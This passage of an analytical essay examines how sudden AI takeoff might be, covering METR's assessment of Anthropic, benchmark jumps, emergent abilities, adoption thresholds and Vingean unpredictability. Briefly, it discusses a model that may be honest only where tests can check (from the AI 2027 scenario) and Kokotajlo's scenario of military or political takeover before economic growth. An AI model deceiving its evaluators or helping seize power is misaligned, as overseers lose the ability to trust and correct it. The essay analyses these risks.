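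Progress on one recent benchmark looks much more like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gives the best AI score at its release in March 2026 as about 0.5%. On the foundation's standard set-up, which allows the fairest comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra scored 99.9% the same day in a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so scores depend on the tools around the model as well as on the model itself.

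We can't call the rise to 62.7% a discontinuity, because the benchmark was only six months old and had no earlier trend to compare it with. Percentage scores can also make steady improvement look like a leap. Suppose an AI has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it is 59% reliable at each step, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time, but at 95% reliability it succeeds about 60% of the time. The ECI shows no comparable leap over the same months, although averaging could hide a leap in one kind of ability.

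In half a year, the best systems went from failing almost completely on ARC-AGI-3 to succeeding more often than not. This is still a good reason to distrust one common argument for a gradual takeoff, which is that AGI must be far away because there is something AI can't do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public benchmarks cover only released models. METR examined unreleased models at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

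METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year". Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

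The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the data in the right way, and other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Only the first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration never happened.

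Unreleased models also account for some of the increase. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute hasn't started growing faster. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributes so much to AI partly because it doesn't think hiring, new data or a research breakthrough can explain why the acceleration has lasted so long, though they might have started it.

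Outsiders can't check most of this. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable motive, but it means outsiders can only treat the 80% figure as the opinion of well-informed people. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that some of those people disagreed with one another.

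Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and faster individuals don't make a company faster by the same amount.

nostalgebraist proposes another explanation. OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they did in late 2025, by about the same factor. Perhaps Anthropic simply began large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. On this reading there were not two accelerations, one on top of the other. Each company sped up once, and the frontier followed whichever was ahead.

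This is a serious alternative, partly because it also answers the point about duration. OpenAI's faster trend lasted well beyond 2024, so a change in training methods can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time. But nostalgebraist had sparse public data, and METR saw non-public evidence about causes.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This needn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, because companies can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

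### Acceleration and discontinuity

Even if METR is right about the speed and its cause, it has found an acceleration rather than a discontinuity. In an acceleration the trend line becomes steeper, while in a discontinuity the score jumps to a new level and may then continue at the old rate. The two are easy to confuse after only a year. Anthropic's AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which at METR's ratio implies about 15 points a year before. The table compares three simple possibilities, starting from October 2025:

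| What happens | Points gained after one year | Points gained after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old trend continues | 15 | 30 |
| Progress accelerates to 29 points a year | 29 | 58 |
| Scores jump 14 points once, then follow the old trend | 29 | 44 |

The last two rows are identical after one year. After two years they differ by 14 points, which is nearly a year of progress at the old rate.

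METR's analysis counts against a single jump with no change in slope. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a steeper slope also fits quite well. The jump is substantial and comes when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and the slope afterwards is 1.63 times as steep. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, previously the company's largest, so a jump at that point would be unsurprising and wouldn't require AI to have done any of the research. With so few models, it is also fairly easy to fit both a jump and a new slope.

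An intelligence explosion would require the slope to keep rising, not just rise once. As far as anyone can tell from the public data, Anthropic's trend has looked roughly straight since it steepened in late 2025, and OpenAI's since it steepened in 2024.

The index may also exaggerate how much has changed, because it measures tasks that are easy to check. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Ramez Naam has since extended his comparison of benchmarks with real research tasks, and found that AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for unclear or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Predictions from ECI scores were 41 and 33 times too long, respectively. None of these figures comes from Anthropic, so they can't establish whether its acceleration was real,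 but they suggest that progress in the laboratory need not double when points on an index do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, reports that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### How forecasters read the evidence

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company would cross if AI sped up its progress to about twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the review or see the redacted evidence, believes that Anthropic has already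 crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, the total was two. For the total to reach four without faster growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty.

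Better methods in turn depend on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only the researchers speed up, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine (three squared) times as much research labour, so Cotra's range of two to three becomes roughly four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten, as if every researcher at Anthropic did ten days' work each day.

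She notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain staff reported. METR considered those reports very weak evidence, so I am less impressed by the similarity.

The estimate also depends heavily on the doubling it starts from. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, as METR found with all developers included, better methods need to contribute only 1.8 units. The same calculation then gives about three times as much research labour instead of nine.

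Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. If it does, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it isn't confident in this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. But Cotra also argues that ideas keep getting harder to find, so AI has to help researchers more and more just to keep progress at its new speed. Whether that help grows fast enough to speed progress up again depends on r, and estimates of r vary too widely to tell.

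Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who worked on the *AI 2027* forecast, puts the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

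Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%, or, in his own words, 10% to 20% over the next three years. He doubts that a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data could support a loop strong enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. His median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil says he disagrees with both Christiano and Kokotajlo about how much to believe in such a loop, so even Christiano, the best-known defender of continuous progress, takes a very fast takeoff more seriously than Erdil does.

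Their predictions for 2027 differ much more than their probabilities do. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

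## How fast AI progress becomes fast change in the world

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about what AI will be able to do in 2027. Whichever of them is right, the rest of the world could change much faster or much more slowly than AI does. "Sudden" here mainly means fast, although a small step along a smooth trend can also produce a jump in something people care about.

### Steady progress on a task with 1,000 steps

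The ten-step example for ARC-AGI-3 becomes more extreme if the AI has to get 1,000 steps right. As long as a mistake at one step doesn't make mistakes at the others any more likely, the chance of finishing the task is the chance of getting one step right, multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

| Success at each step | Average number of mistakes | Success at the whole task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% |
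| 99.9% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.99%, which looks like almost no progress, while the number of mistakes falls steadily, by a factor of ten from each row to the next. But someone who needs the whole task done sees the machine go from never working to usually working.

How sudden this feels depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer. If the error rate per step starts at 0.5% and halves every year, success at the whole task rises from under 1% to about 54% in three years. If the error rate falls tenfold a year, the same rise takes about 11 months. METR's recent time horizons would imply roughly a tenfold yearly fall if all of their growth came from fewer mistakes per step.

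Real tasks are often more forgiving, because people notice their mistakes and fix them. An AI could do this too. If it gets 99% of steps right at first and then fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, it ends up with 99.9% of steps right. Its chance of finishing a 1,000-step task rises from almost nothing to 37%, even though it is no better at getting each step right the first time.

### Whether "emergent" abilities are real

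Researchers have argued about a version of this problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities in large language models. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an ability is emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some kinds of coding. If abilities really appear this way, a company can't predict what its next model will do by extrapolating from smaller ones.

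In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains, the chance of a correct answer can rise smoothly while a test that marks each answer right or wrong still shows a leap. Similarly, if the AI in the 1,000-step task got partial credit for each correct step, its scores would be 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, which wouldn't look like a new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted results on smoother measures, jumps of this kind became gradual curves.

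Later research found that smoother scoring doesn't remove every apparent jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models at different points in their training on two sets of multiple-choice exams. Besides marking answers right or wrong, they measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only once the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. This threshold is real, but after crossing it, models improved faster rather than all at once.

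*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned to add numbers and differed only in their random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that progress can still look gradual across many such models. A larger model may therefore just have better odds of learning a skill. A researcher who trains a hundred small models would see those odds rise gradually with size, but a company that can afford to train its largest model only once would see it either learn the skill or not.

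Schaeffer and colleagues therefore seem to be right about many of the jumps but not all. Even where they are right, all-or-nothing scoring can still be the best guide to what happens outside a laboratory. A translation of a novel with ten wrong words is still worth reading, so partial credit describes its value fairly well. But a mathematical proof with one false step in 1,000 isn't a proof, and a program with one wrong line may not run. For those tasks, a sudden jump in scores reflects a real jump in what people can do with the model, even if the model itself improved gradually. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the form of a measure matters less than what it means for mastery of the task.

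### Adoption thresholds

Companies deciding whether to use AI face another all-or-nothing choice. Suppose an employee does a job for $40, and AI can do it for $160, including the cost of paying someone to check the result. If the AI's cost halves every year, it is $80 after one year, $40 after two and $20 after three. Although the cost falls at a steady rate, the company has no reason to switch for the first two years, and by the third it can halve the cost of the job by switching.

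Reliability matters here as well as price. If an AI gets 99% of steps right, a 1,000-step job will contain about ten mistakes, and finding them may take a person longer than doing the job. At 99.99%, a company might check only a sample.

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that once a technology is useful enough to be worth adopting, productivity usually rises very quickly where people adopt it, and then that burst of growth ends fairly soon. He cites a 2024 study of electrification by Fiszbein and colleagues, and a 2005 study by Bartel of machines that use information technology. He calls the results "little local Singularities". He therefore doubts that smoothly improving AI would produce smoothly rising economic output. His argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion, because AI can cross these thresholds of usefulness while improving at its current rate.

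Sudden changes in individual firms can add up to a gradual change in the whole economy. Suppose every firm doubles its output in the year that it adopts AI. If they all adopt it in the same year, the economy doubles in a year. If 4% of them adopt it each year for 25 years, the economy grows by 4% in the first year and about 2% in the last. Both rates would look normal. Electrification was closer to the second case, since manufacturers as a whole took decades to switch from steam power.

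AI might bring more firms to their thresholds at once than electricity did. Firms in many industries use the same few models, and a company can update a model for all its customers in a day. If a law firm and an accountancy both need AI to make fewer mistakes in long documents, they could find it useful in the same month. But they have different clients, insurers and regulators, so one may start using it years before the other.

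### Why sudden progress can have gradual effects

In 2025 *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, made the best-known case that AI will change the world slowly, with economic and social transformation "on the timescale of decades". It divides technological change into three stages, which a review in the legal journal Jotwell illustrates with law firms. Invention is building a better language model. Innovation is turning that model into a useful product, such as a tool for legal research. Diffusion is persuading law firms to use the tool widely. Each stage moves at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow where mistakes have serious consequences, because organisations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators.

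Suppose a new medical tool takes four years to invent, two years to turn into a product and twenty years to spread through hospitals. If AI cuts the first stage to a week, the whole process still takes about 22 years instead of 26. Even superhuman inventors couldn't shorten it much more without speeding up the other two stages.

But AI could speed up those stages too. It could write the applications to regulators, train the staff and connect the new tool to the hospital's old software. Companies also have to change less to adopt an AI that can use the same programs as an employee than factories did to adopt electric motors. And a new company can organise around AI from the start and take customers from firms that adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for hospitals than for software, and least convincing for AI companies, which don't have to persuade a customer to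 use what they invent. The newsletter essay *Is This the Singularity?* cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80% of the company's new code in May 2026.

Noah Smith's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (July 2026) gives an example of AI progress without much effect on the world. An AI model had just disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, an 87-year-old math problem, but there were slightly more long-distance truckers than a decade earlier, and most people still commuted, worked at a screen and collected a salary. This fits his later argument about thresholds, because a technology just short of being worth adopting has almost no effect on the people who would use it.

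### How much businesses use AI now

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that the surveys measure different things. The lowest figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asks a representative sample of American employers whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Among American businesses in the payments company Ramp's data, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but over a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

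The Census figures are the most useful for measuring speed, because the Bureau repeats its survey every two weeks. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the results collected in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If it kept rising in a straight line, every business would be using AI in about nine years. We can't extend the series further back, because the Bureau previously asked only about producing goods or services and now asks about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Bureau also began calling AI "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 to comply with an executive order. The new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents, since the share was 25.0% by 1 November.

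Larger firms are much more likely to use AI. In Willison's chart of the Census data, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Counting firms can therefore understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, the share was 18% of firms but 32% when weighted by employment. Use also varies by industry. In May, about 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 14% in retail, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

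Firms that use AI also tend to use it lightly. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and only 2% of firms reported that it had reduced employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two thirds regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

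More ambitious uses of AI, such as agents, are spreading faster in large organisations than in smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports McKinsey's finding that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. But the share of respondents who saw any positive effect of AI on operating profit was 37%, almost the same as in 2025 (Diario TI, *Impacto financiero de la IA*, 2026).

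Businesses have predicted their own use of AI fairly well, but they have been worse at predicting its effects. Around the end of 2025, the Census Bureau's survey suggested that 22% of firms would be using AI within six months, and the actual share in July 2026 was just under 22%. In McKinsey's survey, however, the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who later said it had. Narayanan and Kapoor's account would lead us to expect the effects of AI to lag behind its adoption in this way.

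These figures all cover a period when AI mostly helped people do parts of their jobs. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do whole jobs, because many firms might find such AI worth adopting at about the same time.

### Progress that outsiders can't see

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so capabilities can advance without any diffusion. In autumn 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Nobody outside the company could use the model, so the public learned what it could do from the announcement.

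A delay in releasing models can make steady progress look like a jump. Suppose a company improves its internal models by 2 points a month on some index and releases one model a year. Outsiders see no progress for 12 months and then a gain of 24 points. If the company decides its models are too dangerous or too valuable to sell, outsiders may see nothing for much longer, while the company keeps using the models for research.

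METR's report on Anthropic, which covered unreleased models, changed several forecasters' minds, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Even Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon. Mowshowitz thinks many of these forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, because the companies had already described how quickly they were moving. He may be right, but it is reasonable to give a claim more weight after an outside group has examined the evidence.

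Kokotajlo argues that the most important moment in a takeoff could come before economic growth speeds up. He calls it the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of better AI, but they could require different abilities and take different amounts of time, so there is no particular reason for them to happen together.

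Advanced AI might shift political or military power before it has much effect on the economy. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government builds human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run, or about $88 million a year for one copy running continuously. That is too expensive to replace ordinary office workers, so the AI would barely affect the economy. But a government or political faction could easily afford a few copies to plan its strategy. A military or political takeover may also take less time than raising the growth rate of the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established businesses. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.

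His historical example is European colonialism, a large change in who held power that did not at first show up in world output. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the world's oceans, but world output still seemed to be on the same trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

Kokotajlo doesn't consider this argument conclusive, and he accepts that a point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. He shows convincingly that output is an unreliable warning, but other warnings are still possible. By the time AI could take over a country, its makers would probably have plenty of customers, and other people would probably have seen weaker systems do alarming things. Those signs would be missing only if the most capable systems were kept secret and quickly became far more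 capable than the public ones.

### Four combinations of capability and diffusion

Capability and diffusion can each be fast or slow, and outsiders would notice different things in each case:

| Capability | Diffusion | What people would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | Fast | New abilities, job losses and cheaper services would arrive within months of one another, before official statistics could record them. |
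| Fast | Slow | AI would solve famous problems and set records on tests, while most jobs, shops and hospitals stayed much the same. |
| Slow | Fast | Test scores would hardly move, but many firms would reorganise within a year or two because AI had become cheap or reliable enough. |
| Slow | Slow | Each year would bring slightly better tools and slightly more use of them, with time to change laws between one stage and the next. |

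The situation in autumn 2026 looks most like the second row. It could move to the first if AI became reliable enough to do whole jobs. If progress stalled, it could move to the third, because three quarters of American businesses hadn't yet started using the AI that already existed.

The second and fourth rows look almost the same in statistics on jobs and growth. Test scores could distinguish them, but only if the companies released their best models or let outsiders test them.

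## Why the effects of much better AI are hard to predict

Tests and surveys can show what AI does now, but they are much less useful for predicting what the world would be like once AI was far more capable than people. This uncertainty makes a sudden takeoff "weird", whether its effects turn out to be good or bad.

Vernor Vinge first ran into the problem as a science-fiction writer, when the editor John Campbell rejected his story about greatly amplified intelligence with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, opens its entry *Vingean uncertainty* with Vinge's recollection of this. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that the more technically careful science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but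 their extrapolations now put it in the near future. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and he called its arrival the Singularity because our existing models of the world would stop working.

Vinge predicted that as superhuman AI approached, machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs and new ideas would spread faster. He thought the final step might surprise even the researchers who took it. But he had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two later.

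Speed was only part of Vinge's reason. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. For a mind running a million times faster than ours, a one-hour meeting would last 114 years, but we could still imagine roughly what it was thinking about. It is harder to imagine the thoughts of a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He thought our best guesses about the future should start from strong superhumanity, although we understand it less than the weak kind.

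Vinge's main example of strangeness was minds that can be copied and merged. Suppose a lawyer makes 1,000 copies of herself to prepare a case and merges them when it ends. It would be unclear whether every copy should get a wage and a vote, or whom a court should punish after the merger if one copy had committed a crime. Our ideas of fairness depend on minds staying separate. Vinge therefore thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", even if people brought it about as kindly as possible. He also considered human extinction a real possibility.

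Robin Hanson later wrote a book that used ordinary supply and demand to analyse an economy of human minds copied into computers. If copying a good worker is cheap, for example, competition pushes wages down towards the cost of running one more copy. So a world could be very strange and still follow known economic rules.

Hanson had also pressed Vinge to be more precise in an email debate that he collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. Vinge reduced his position to two claims. He said that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson complained that this meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The complaint seems fair, because Vinge's claims don't specify which things would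 be hard to understand, or why.

At least four things could make the effects of much better AI hard to predict. People can't predict every decision made by a system more capable than they are, and they may not know its goals. Small errors in estimates of growth rates compound over time, and many large changes could arrive at once.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play chess as well as it did. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and would usually succeed. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2008 as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

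Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how Deep Blue's unpredictability differs from randomness. On each turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. If you give a move a 5% chance, you should expect it equally often from either player. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. When a move surprises you, it is probably a good move you missed if Deep Blue made it, and probably a blunder if RandomBlue did.

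Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turned the chess case into a general proof in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the prediction must be impossible.

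This is the chess argument applied to every subject, and it doesn't prove much more. It rules out predicting every decision, but someone could predict 99% of them without contradiction. A club player can often predict a grandmaster's move when only one move avoids losing the queen. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction is possible, and the subtitle of the journal version of *Unpredictability of AI* refers only to "All Actions". The proof also assumes that people must predict in their heads. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification "without machine aid", which matters because anyone with a copy of a chess program can find its next move by running it. Doing the same with an AI that acts in the world would require simulating its surroundings too.

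Vingean uncertainty doesn't always make the *effects* of AI strange. Most patients can't predict what a good doctor will prescribe, but they can reasonably expect to get better. In noughts and crosses, even a superintelligence would be predictable, because people already know how to play perfectly. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a chess program whose moves baffle a novice is still easy to predict outside the game, since it won't reach out and upset the board.

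The comparison with chess fails when people care how the AI reaches its goal. Nobody minds which moves Deep Blue uses to win. But suppose a government asks a superintelligence to halve the price of electricity. It could build reactors, cover farmland with solar panels or persuade people to use less power. Someone who knows only that it will succeed doesn't know what will happen to the farmland. Yampolskiy similarly says that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most have bad side effects. He doesn't prove this, but it is more relevant to the effects of AI than his proof is.

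### Not knowing the goal

Deep Blue's programmers could predict the result of a game because they had written its goal. Companies don't write the goals of today's AI systems this way. They train a system on text and tasks, reward it for behaving well, and then try to work out what it has learned.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, researchers can't tell whether their model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about things the tests can check. The passage appears in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario. Either kind of model would pass every test, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the two would behave differently only where nobody could check.

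This makes the chess example less reassuring. If you are only 90% sure that a program's goal is to win rather than lose, making it stronger can't make you more than 90% sure that it will win. Greater ability makes the outcome more certain only if you know the goal, and otherwise it makes the possible outcomes more extreme.

Arbital suggests that if a system's past actions had some simple result in common, we might infer that this result was its goal and expect its future actions to have the same result. This works well when the system keeps doing the same kind of thing, but badly when it has just become able to do things it could never do before, as might happen during a sudden takeoff.

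### Small differences in growth rates

Even someone who understood an AI system perfectly could be badly wrong about how good it would be in two years. Suppose some ability doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so it grows by a factor of 64. If it doubles every three months instead, there are eight doublings and the factor is 256:

| Time | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 3 months |
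| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8 times | 16 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 256 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 4,096 times |

METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months, so doubling times of three and four months are both realistic. Starting from tasks that take a person four hours, the slower rate leads in two years to tasks of about six working weeks, and the faster one to tasks of about half a year. An AI that can do six weeks of work alone might be a very good assistant, while one that can do half a year of work alone might run the project.

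The same error is much smaller when measured in time, because the slower trend also reaches a factor of 256, just eight months after the faster one. So a forecaster who is nearly right about when something will happen can still be very wrong about what the world will be like on a particular day. This matters more in a sudden takeoff, because much more changes in a few months. If AI also speeds up AI research, the growth rate changes too, and the errors get larger.

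Researchers' estimates of growth rates often differ by more than the rates in the table do. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. For 2022 to 2024, the 90% confidence interval for annual growth runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Over two years, that is a range of 2.25-fold to 139-fold.

An error like this spoiled an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra of when AI would transform the world. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing power would become. But she expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200% a year. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7, and 200% to a factor of 243. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition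 task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. She had said that she was least certain about this part of the model.

### A century in a decade

The effects of one new technology can be hard to foresee even when its growth rate is known, and the effects of many arriving together would be harder still. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925.

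In this version of history, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. Thirty former colonies become independent and write constitutions within a year, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis takes 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

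MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people and institutions would not speed up with the technology. If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same events would just happen faster. To illustrate the difference, they imagine a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Legal schedules would also stay the same. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which in a tenfold acceleration would be like waiting five months.

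Technologies wouldn't all speed up equally either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, which needs slow experiments. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, inventions would therefore arrive in a different order than they did in the real century, and some would arrive long before the things that people had used to manage them.

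The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of changes. Ten large changes form 45 pairs that could affect each other, while 100 form 4,950. Someone in 1995 who understood mobile phones and the internet separately could still have failed to predict social media. People normally see what one technology has done before the next arrives, and correct their expectations. In a compressed decade, they would have to predict the second technology's effects without knowing the first's.

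MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid social change, which depends on how quickly people adopt new inventions. They don't claim that faster progress would be worse than slower progress.

### What stays predictable

Vinge's critics replied that some things would stay predictable even after superintelligence arrived. Yampolskiy collects several of their arguments. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. For example, an arbitrarily intelligent chemist can't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. Nick Bostrom thought that competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economics predicts, and that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light.

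Physics also limits what a superintelligence could predict. AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Because nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, no amount of intelligence could predict the thirteenth bounce.

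Some aims are useful for almost any goal, so we can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. If it had superconducting cables, we could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, even if we didn't know what the electricity was for. An AI with the goal of curing diseases and one with the goal of proving theorems could both use more computing power. Yampolskiy says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will share such aims. That seems too strong, since an AI whose only goal is to finish one small task and then switch itself off has little use for more computers.

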